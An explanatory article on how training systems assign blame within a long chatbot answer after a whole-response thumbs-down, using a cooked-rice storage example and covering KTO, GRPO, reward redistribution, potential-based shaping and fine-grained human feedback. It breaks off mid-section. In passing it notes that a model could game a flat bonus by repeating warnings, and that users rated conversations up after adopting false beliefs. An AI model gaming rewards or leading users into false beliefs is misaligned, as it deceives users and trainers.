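# Locating which part of a long response caused a negative rating

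## What does a thumbs-down on a long answer tell a training system?

Most AI chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click on either is a whole-response rating, a single judgement of the entire answer that doesn't show where any fault lies. Companies collect these clicks, and some use them in training, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update of GPT-4o. But a language model produces an answer through a long series of small choices, and training has to act on those choices. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier choice is responsible for an outcome, with blame counted as negative credit. Research on credit assignment in language models is recent and growing fast. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

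Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to store cooked rice. The answer has five sentences and 200 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, usually a word or part of one. The first two sentences cover cooling the rice quickly and sealing it in a container. The third, 20 tokens long, gives a storage time of three weeks in the refrigerator, which is dangerously wrong. The last two cover reheating and are fine. The user clicks thumbs-down and leaves without commenting.

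### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Seen this way, the model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole rice answer is the product of 200 such probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

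$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{200} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. Nothing in the model corresponds to the answer as a whole, so training can make the answer less likely only by making some of its tokens less likely, each given the text before it.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Early in training, developers adjust them so that the model gives high probability to the token that really came next, first in a huge body of text and then in a smaller set of good answers. Training on human judgements usually comes after that, and it can make a token either more or less likely. The training program works out how each parameter affects the token's log-probability, then adjusts all the parameters slightly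 to raise or lower it. In reinforcement learning, the direction and size of the adjustment come from the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response or token did than some baseline.

The probabilities at each position add up to one, so when one token becomes less likely, others gain what it loses. If a penalty makes "weeks" less likely after "for three", "days" or "months" may become more likely, and the penalty doesn't specify which.

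### Three routes from a click to a parameter update

**As a label for a reward model.** Having a person judge every answer that a model writes during training would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and to score answers in people's place. The usual recipe starts from pairs of answers to the same question, with a person picking the better one. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores:

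$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so people need not hold to a consistent absolute scale. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) counts this as a real benefit, because the same person may rate the same response differently depending on mood. A bare thumbs-down has no such protection. It is an absolute verdict on one answer that has no partner.

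A developer can still use a thumbs-down to train a plain classifier. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart-shaped "Love" reactions. They gave a model a million examples, each consisting of a response, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 or 0 for whether the user had left a heart, and trained it to predict the label. A thumbs-down can serve as the label instead, with the sign reversed. *WildReward* (2026) concludes that an earlier satisfied-or-not classifier cannot serve as a reward model because it fails to capture how responses rank against one another. At Meta, though, the classifier's average score across ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts, and training hard to maximize the score raised that rate by 28%. But the label covers the answer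 as a whole, so all 200 tokens of the rice answer enter the dataset with a single 0.

A thumbs-down can be used as an unpaired label in a direct loss, which adjusts the policy from the labels without a reward model. The best-known direct method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. But DPO also needs pairs, and the rice user saw only one answer.

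Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for a partner. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO starts from how far training has moved the answer's probability:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy. It compares this with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted on answers in general. The value of an answer is then

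$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, with $\lambda_y$ standing for whichever of the two weights applies. The weights set how much good and bad labels count, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. After a thumbs-down, the loss falls as the model becomes less likely to write that answer, relative to its general drift.

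Because $r_\theta$ is a sum over the answer's tokens, differentiating the formula gives each token's log-probability the same coefficient, $\lambda_U \beta\, \sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is evaluated at $\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)$. At the start of training, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero, so with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, the coefficient is 0.025 for every token in the rice answer, including those in "container" and "three weeks". It shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability moves far from the reference point in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in this, because an example that the model struggles to fit may be mislabelled. They concede that KTO may also skip hard but necessary examples.

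KTO is an effective way to train on unpaired labels. In experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it still did so after 90% of the good examples were discarded. These results concern the overall quality of the trained model, which can improve even if no single penalty falls on the part of a response that caused the negative rating.

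In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards answers that receive higher rewards. The reward can be a reward model's score or the rating itself, coded as +1 or −1. In both cases, as Chan and colleagues formulate it, the reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole score. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate at each token how well the answer is going, which gives it some basis for distinguishing between tokens. Zhang notes that the accuracy of these estimates is disputed. A popular successor to PPO drops the additional network.

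### Uniform credit

That successor is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a reward model or an automatic check gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

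The token's position $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token in an answer receives the same value. This is called uniform credit.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the rice question. Six get a reward of 1 and two get 0, including the one with the false storage time. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the 200 tokens in that answer gets an advantage of −1.73. Only 20 of those tokens belong to the false sentence. The other 180 contain no error but receive the same penalty. This undercounts the wrongly penalized tokens, because most of the false sentence ("cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator for") would be the same in a correct version.

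The size of the penalty also depends on the other answers in the group, so the same answer with the same mistake can be penalized very differently. If it is the only bad one among the eight, its tokens get −2.65; if seven of the eight are bad, they get −0.38. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases, because when nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. Bare ratings are also hard to use in GRPO because the user rated one answer and never saw the other seven. A developer normally has to pass the click through a reward model first.

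Even when every token gets the same advantage, some tokens' probabilities change more than others. If the model was already almost certain of a token, such as "the" in "in the refrigerator", the update barely changes the probabilities at that position. A token that was one of several plausible options changes more. The size of the change depends on the model's confidence, not on which token was wrong, so if the model was confident about "three weeks", the false part may be among the tokens that change least.

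Zhang calls uniform credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories". It can work because harmless tokens also appear in answers that earn praise. GRPO can also give different tokens different advantages when it has a score for each step, which a thumbs-down does not provide. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model trained with scores for each step of a mathematical solution did better than one trained with a single score per solution.

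### What can lie behind the click

The rice example is an easy case because its only fault is in one sentence. A user might have given a different version of the answer a thumbs-down for quite different reasons.

| Cause | How it might look in the rice answer | Where it is in the text |
|---|---|---|
| A false sentence | Three weeks in the refrigerator | The third sentence, or a few tokens of it |
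| An omission | No warning about rice left out overnight | Nowhere |
| The tone | A lecturing manner from start to finish | Thinly spread over many tokens |
| The length | Five sentences for a user who wanted one | Nowhere in particular |
| A contradiction | A one-day limit in one sentence and a three-day limit in another, each defensible alone | In the relation between two passages |
| Something outside the response | A slow connection, a bad day, an earlier answer in the chat | Nowhere |

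An omission is the clearest example of a fault that has no location in the response. Every token may be correct, but something is missing. The closest thing to a location is the point where the model stopped, or moved on to reheating, instead of giving the warning. Penalising the tokens at that point discourages a true statement without indicating what should replace it.

Excessive length is a property of the whole response, since cutting any one of several sentences would have helped. Tone is sometimes local, as with one sarcastic remark, but a lecturing manner usually builds up from many word choices that would each go unnoticed alone. The contradiction can be fixed by removing either limit, and a checker who reads the two sentences separately finds nothing wrong with either. One could reasonably blame the later sentence because the model wrote it with the earlier one already in its context,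 but that is a convention, and the rating doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

Negative ratings are hardest for a training system to handle when their cause lies outside the response, because no part of the text should then be blamed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied developers' reactions to a coding assistant inside Google. They warn that a correct answer can annoy someone who doesn't understand it, that a wrong answer can please someone if it sounds right, and that personality and stress also affect reactions. When a refusal is appropriate, any fault lies in the user's request, but Han and colleagues at Meta found that their classifier sometimes gave such refusals low scores because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Applying a safety filter to the training data barely helped.

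Sometimes it is unclear even which answer the user meant to rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed users' thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation. A thumbs-down on the rice answer may reflect irritation that began three questions earlier.

### Who clicks

Users rarely rate responses. Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks and found thumbs ratings on roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversational turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Ratings are also rare when users can vote on smaller units of text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that writes comments on research papers and lets users vote on each comment separately. Of the 27,587 comments shown, 690 (2.5%) received a vote.

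The few users who click are unlikely to be a fair sample, and it is hard to tell in which direction they are biased. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from the common view that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. They took 20,000 AI answers that already had quality scores, kept the half that fell into clear topics, hid the scores and simulated users who clicked more readily when unhappy. About 62% of the answers were good by the hidden scores, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Their best correction raised the estimate to 55%, but it needed outside assumptions about how often each kind of user responds. Without those assumptions, their statistical models missed by 22 to 33 percentage points, because each topic had only two observed counts from which to estimate three unknown quantities. The experiment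 shows how large the distortion can get if unhappy users click more, but it cannot show that real users behave this way, because that behaviour was built into the simulation.

Real thumbs data are mostly positive. Of the 563,612 Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues sampled from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% were thumbs-up, and the share rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% by autumn 2025. The votes on review comments also leaned positive, with 1.44 up for each one down. Satisfied users may be more likely to rate, or most answers may simply be good. The same ratings fit very different levels of satisfaction equally well, depending on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If dissatisfied Claude users were 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, which is the central assumption in Morandi and Viswanathan's best model, a 79.8% positive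 share would imply that about 91% of users were satisfied. If satisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to rate, the figure would be about 61%.

People may also be more likely to complain in writing than with buttons, though the evidence comes from different products and groups of users. When Nam and colleagues looked at the tone of developers' next messages instead of their button ratings, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar scarcity of written praise, at 1.25% of user messages, and attributes it to satisfied users often just ending the conversation.

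The absence of a rating is hard to use as a label. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a visible signal as the product of two hidden factors, whether the user held the opinion and whether the user was inclined to act on it. In its example, people often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a good conversational reply, so a missing copy means different things in the two settings. The same reasoning applies to a thumbs-down, which requires a user to dislike the answer and bother to click, so its absence is weak evidence that the answer was sound.

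The ratings still reflect something real about users' experience, and averaged over many users, they can guide a model's training. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were about 7% lower.

Ratings also depend on what users are able to notice, and this selection is more troubling for locating a fault. Someone who knows that rice does not keep for three weeks can object to the third sentence but had little need to ask, while someone who did need to ask may find the answer clear and complete and click thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the Claude ratings. Conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's help got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

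## Can many whole-response ratings reveal the faulty part?

A thumbs-down on the rice answer gives a training system one rating for five sentences. That rating fits equally well whether the fault is in the false third sentence, in the second, or spread across all five. Ratings of other answers can show which explanation is more likely. Suppose users like a second answer that is identical except that it gives a storage time of three days. The storage time in the first answer then probably caused the thumbs-down, because nothing else changed.

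Ratings can only distinguish between parts that vary separately. If the model ends every answer containing the false storage time with the same remark about smell, and never uses that remark elsewhere, even a million ratings won't show which of the two caused the low scores. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from final outcomes, gives the general limit: when nobody labels the individual steps, any test of whether a step was correct must rely on how the step changes the distribution of outcomes. A false sentence that users never notice doesn't change the ratings, so no number of them will reveal it.

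### One label for a bag of items

Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1990s as multiple-instance learning. The learner receives bags of items, and only the bags have labels. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. Here, each answer is a bag, its sentences are the items, and a thumbs-down is the positive label. A single thumbs-up would then show that no sentence in that answer is faulty, and ratings of a few varied answers could identify the faulty sentence by elimination. Real ratings are too noisy for this, so a learner has to consider how often each sentence appears in disliked answers.

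Learners can predict bag labels well and still be wrong about the items in the bags. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) cites earlier findings that some methods had low accuracy on individual items and that methods generally disagreed about them.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied the idea to reward modelling. They treated a run of behaviour as a bag and its steps as items with unseen rewards. They then trained networks to find step rewards that add up to the score of the whole run, by minimising

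$$\sum_{i} \Big( G(\xi_i) - \sum_{t} R(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2$$

Here $G(\xi_i)$ is the score of run $i$, $s$ and $a$ are the situation and the action at each step, and $h$ is a memory of what came before. The memory lets the value of a step depend on earlier steps, which is necessary when two sentences contradict each other.

The experiments used five simulated control tasks. In one, an agent had to collect a key before a treasure zone gave any reward. Programs supplied the scores instead of people, so Early and colleagues could check the learned step rewards against the true ones. One network learned to predict only the total, and they calculated its step rewards afterwards by subtraction. On the key task it had the lowest error on totals, at 0.360, against 0.391 for the best network that learned step rewards directly. But its average error on the steps was ten times as high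 (0.010 against 0.001), about as bad as that of a network with no memory, though this error varied widely between repeats. Accurate predictions of ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model has attributed a low rating to the right part of a response.

Early and colleagues also swapped some of the labels between runs. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before their best network performed as badly as the memoryless one with clean labels. This result is encouraging for learning from noisy human ratings, but each of their labels was a numerical total, which carries much more information than a click.

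### A harmless line in bad company

Even with unlimited ratings, a simple comparison can point to the wrong part. Suppose a false claim about storage appears in 20% of the model's answers and raises the chance of a thumbs-down from 10% to 60%. A harmless closing line appears in 80% of the answers with the claim and 40% of the others.

| Answer contains | Share of all answers | Chance of a thumbs-down |
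|---|---|---|
| Claim and line | 16% | 60% |
| Claim only | 4% | 60% |
| Line only | 32% | 10% |
| Neither | 48% | 10% |

Answers with the closing line get a thumbs-down 26.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% for answers without it. The line therefore appears to add about 13 percentage points, but the claim causes all of that difference. The thumbs-down rate is 60% for answers with the claim and 10% for answers without it, whether or not they have the line, so the line's estimated effect falls to zero when we compare only answers that match on the claim.

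The second comparison requires holding the claim fixed, which a reward model can't do if it cannot distinguish a safe storage time from a dangerous one. For such a model, the closing line is a useful sign that the answer is probably bad, so scoring the line down improves the model's predictions.

### Why uniform credit is right on average

Reinforcement learning can make the fairer comparison without anyone identifying the claim, because the policy samples each token given all the text before it. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies an answer's reward by the gradient of each token's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the token more likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the core of GRPO as REINFORCE with the group's mean reward subtracted.

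Take one position in an answer, where the text so far is $s$ and the model picks token $a$. Suppose the choice has no effect on the rating, so that the expected reward is the same number $\bar{R}(s)$ for every $a$. The average push from that position is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = \bar{R}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \bar{R}(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \bar{R}(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

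The first step holds because each token is sampled with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The second uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Mishra and colleagues use the same algebra to show that subtracting a baseline introduces no bias.

The cancellation is easy to see in the example. Score a thumbs-down as −1 and anything else as 0, and treat the claim and the closing line as single choices. After the false claim, the average reward is −0.6 with or without the line. The model adds the line 80% of the time, and each time the gradient for the line's log-odds is 0.2. It omits the line 20% of the time, with a gradient of −0.8. The average push is

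$$-0.6 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0$$

Frequent small updates that make the line less likely cancel rare large updates that make it more likely. For the claim, the same calculation gives $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (-0.6) + 0.8 \times (-0.2) \times (-0.1) = -0.08$, so training makes the claim less likely.

The credit a choice receives over many ratings includes its effect on everything the model writes afterwards. The words "cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator for" are harmless, but if they lead this model to a false number more often than another phrasing would, they will receive blame on average. That makes sense for training, though a human editor would mark only the number as wrong.

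Uniform credit can't separate the tokens within a single answer, which Mishra and colleagues call "a fundamental credit assignment failure". But their own algebra implies that averaging over many fresh answers does separate them. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides each token's update into a signal from its own contribution and "aliased credit" from all the other tokens, which it treats as noise. The credit from earlier tokens is noise, because their contributions are already settled when the model chooses the current token and so average out to zero. Some of the credit from later tokens can be deserved, however, because the current token may have influenced them.

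### Bias, variance and cost

Uniform credit on fresh samples is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it has high variance, meaning that individual estimates scatter widely. In the example, if training subtracts the overall average of −0.2 from each reward, the pushes on the claim over 100 answers add up to about −8, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The total for the closing line averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the claim stands out clearly. Over ten answers, the total is about −0.8 for the claim, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and averages zero for the line, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the line will sometimes receive more blame than the claim. A real answer has about 200 token choices, and each adds noise, though most are irrelevant to the rating.

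Giving each step its own reward can reduce the noise, but it may take more computation than it saves. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each solution at five points, had the model write several continuations from each cut, and counted how many reached the correct answer. A segment's credit was the change in that success rate from its start to its end. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with these added step rewards led uniform credit by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates.

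But the continuations took up 91% of all the generated tokens. With an equal token budget, training with step rewards made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for uniform credit, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. For small models on problems that a program can mark, extra samples helped more than assigning credit more accurately. The result may well differ for user ratings, because a program can mark any number of new solutions, but extra rice answers need a reward model to score them, and its mistakes then carry over into training.

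### Where the averaging breaks down

The derivation requires the model to choose tokens with the same probabilities that appear in the gradient, which isn't true of old logs. Suppose the logged answers come from an old model that added the closing line after the claim 80% of the time, while the current model does so 50% of the time. The average push on the line is then $-0.6 \times (0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5) = -0.18$. Training discourages a harmless line only because it is more common in the logs than in the current model's answers. This can happen with direct methods such as KTO when they train on stored ratings. Developers can correct it by weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the old model was, but each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so a few answers soon dominate the average.

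Logs can also omit something that affected both the answer and the rating. Zhang gives two conditions for drawing causal conclusions from logged comparisons. Both versions of a passage must be possible in the same situation, and the choice between them must be unrelated to anything else that influences the outcome. Zhang proves that without such conditions, it can be impossible to know even whether the credit is positive or negative. In a rice version of the proof, an app adds the closing line for beginners and omits it for experts, but the log doesn't record users' expertise, and every user is satisfied. The log is consistent with the line helping, because beginners might have been unhappy without it. It is also consistent with the line doing harm if shown to everyone, because experts might have been unhappy with it.

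Even with fresh answers, part of a response can affect whether users click a rating button. If the closing line is "Let me know if this helped", more dissatisfied users may click the negative rating button. The line would then change the recorded ratings without changing anyone's opinion of the answer, and training would make the line less likely.

Small samples can provide no signal at all. Mishra and colleagues point out that when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same rating, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

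A network also shares parameters across contexts, so the same ones produce the storage time for rice, the storage time for pasta and the closing line. An update that correctly makes the false claim less likely can therefore change the other outputs too. More ratings won't average out this effect, because it is a consistent result of correct updates rather than sampling noise.

### Moving blame without changing the best policy

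If uniform credit is too noisy, a developer can divide the rating unevenly among the tokens, which is called reward redistribution. This is safe in the limited sense that it doesn't change the best policy, which *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved for cases where the pieces add up to the original reward on every sequence. Each policy then earns the same expected total as before, so the ranking of policies can't change.

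The guarantee is limited because it covers absurd divisions as well as sensible ones. A developer could put the entire penalty for the rice answer on its first word and still preserve the total. An algorithm that assigns each token only the rewards that come after it would then never penalise the false sentence, so it could not find the best policy, even though that policy would be unchanged.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal division gives each step the change it makes to the expected final reward:

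$$r_t = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In the example, score a thumbs-down as 0 and anything else as 1. The expected score is 0.8 before the answer begins and 0.4 once the model has made the false claim, so the claim receives −0.4. The closing line leaves the expectation at 0.4 and receives nothing. If the user does click thumbs-down, a further −0.4 remains that no sentence accounts for, because even an answer with the false claim had a 40% chance of escaping one.

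RUDDER estimates these changes with a network that reads the sequence and predicts the final reward at every step. Each step's reward is the change from the previous prediction. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it raised scores on Atari games. But it divides the reward correctly only if its predictions are accurate. If the network doesn't detect the false claim, its prediction may drop at the closing line instead, and that line will again receive the negative reward.

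*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists other methods that make different compromises. Some fit step rewards to the total by least squares, one spreads the total evenly over all steps, and one fits the total using a random selection of steps.

Potential-based shaping leaves the original reward in place and adds to it. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives a number to every partial answer. Moving from text $s$ to longer text $s'$ then earns an extra

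$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for text. The extras cancel in sequence and leave only $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. If the potential of every finished answer is zero, all answers to a question gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this preserves the best policy whatever the potential. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may alter the best policy unless one knows more about the task. A flat bonus for each food-safety warning, for example, is not a difference of potentials, and a model could collect it repeatedly by repeating the warning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of changes that leave the best policies as they were.

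Shaping has a drawback for speed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow.

The same algebra limits what ratings can reveal. If a set of token scores explains the ratings perfectly, adding a shaping term whose potential is zero at the start and at the end leaves every answer's total unchanged, so no number of ratings can distinguish the old scores from the new ones. The penalty could be on "weeks", on the full stop after it or on the answer's last token. Given enough variety, the ratings can still determine how much each choice changes the expected rating, because that is the same for all these sets of scores.

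### Does learning need step-by-step labels?

Many researchers assumed that learning from whole-response labels must take far more data than learning from a label for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it does not. They fit step rewards to totals by least squares, much as Early and colleagues did, and use them to predict how well a new policy $\pi$ would do. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error satisfies

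$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled runs, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, took it. Learning from step labels depends on the same coverage, so using whole-run labels instead worsens the bound by at most a factor that is a power of $H$.

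Learned rewards can be too high for the opening of a run and too low for its ending, and still give the right total. But when many openings lead to the same situation and many endings follow from it, the totals can be right for every combination only if all those openings have nearly the same error. The remaining errors have the form of a shaping term, which doesn't harm the choice of policy. The theorem therefore guarantees good estimates of a policy's total reward. It doesn't guarantee that any individual step reward is correct, which is a serious gap when the goal is to locate a fault.

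The argument also depends on different runs passing through the same situation. For a language model working token by token, the situation is the whole text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of situations then reduces to coverage of entire responses. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to pick each of 200 tokens in an answer, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. The bound becomes useless, although a reward model that generalises well may do much better than the worst case.

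One solution is to describe the situation more coarsely, for instance by the claims an answer has made so far. Thousands of differently worded answers would then share the description "has said that rice keeps for three weeks". Using sentences as steps also reduces $H$ from 200 to 5, which cuts the $H^3$ factor in the bound on the number of ratings from 8 million to 125. But the description now has to contain everything that affects the rating. If it leaves out tone, or an earlier sentence that a later one contradicts, there may be no set of step rewards that adds up to the right total. With the full text as the description, such a set always exists, because the whole score can be put on the last token, but this doesn't show which part of the answer caused the rating.

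The theorem also assumes that each label is the exact total for an independent run from one known policy. Jia and colleagues extend it to noisy choices between pairs of answers, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of possible scores grows. User ratings fit neither version, because they are clicks on single answers from users who chose to rate them.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that keep collecting new data. They again found that learning from totals is nearly equivalent to learning from step rewards when coverage is good. But they also constructed two-step problems in which learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts as the number of features in the reward grows. In another construction, relevant to common practice, a learner that first fits a reward model to the totals and then plans as though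 that model were settled can keep gathering uninformative data, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward model and the estimates of future reward together, and by favouring optimistic estimates so that the learner tries actions whose value is still uncertain.

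## What is gained when people mark the faulty passages themselves?

A reader who highlights the third sentence of the rice answer and labels it "false" gives a training system information it would otherwise have to infer from many ratings. The highlight shows where the fault is, and the label distinguishes a false claim from a rude or irrelevant one. Both depend on the reader's judgment, and a reader may mark the wrong passage or miss a fault.

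### A reward for each part of the answer

Training on such marks largely began with *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which calls its method Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wu and colleagues built a dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, from ambiguous factual questions paired with relevant Wikipedia passages. They trained a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Online workers then marked every error they could find in one answer to each of 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions.

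The workers looked for three kinds of error. Two workers marked the same 300 answers but rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each kind of error over a stretch of text that people did agree on.

| Kind of error | Text that gets one score | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
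| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers could not mark missing information in the answer, so they marked the sentences the answer should have used from the Wikipedia passages. They also wrote a corrected version of each answer.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance and factual models take an answer with a separator before each segment and predict, at each separator, whether the next segment contains an error. For training, a segment is labeled faulty if a worker marked that kind of error in any part of it, so the factual model gets the same label whether the worker marks only "three weeks" or the whole sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It was trained on 6,821 pairs of answers, ranked automatically by how much of the information in the worker's corrected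 version each one covered.

During training with PPO, token $t$ receives the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the kinds of error and $j$ over the segments for that kind. $T_j^k$ is the position of a segment's last token, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one at that position and zero elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's score. In the relevance and factual models, it is +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the initial model.

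Suppose the reward models score the rice answer correctly and each sentence is a single segment. The last token of each sound sentence then gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The last token of the third sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, because the sentence is relevant but false. If PPO's additional network predicted another sound sentence, the reward is 1.0 lower than predicted.

PPO passes the shortfall back to earlier tokens. With the setting Wu and colleagues chose, the shortfall shrinks by 5% with each token back, ignoring any other discounting. If the four sound sentences have 45 tokens each, the end of the second sentence receives 36% of the blame for the third, and the end of the first receives about 4%. The two sentences on reheating receive none. This is much more precise than uniform credit, though the sentence before the error still receives some blame.

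### Did the location help?

The study's clearest test of location used no human marks. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue passages that tend to provoke toxic text, with an automatic toxicity scorer as the reward model. In one version, the whole continuation received a single score, and in the other, each sentence received the change in score it caused. These changes add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so the second version redistributes the reward in the way RUDDER does and leaves the best policy unchanged.

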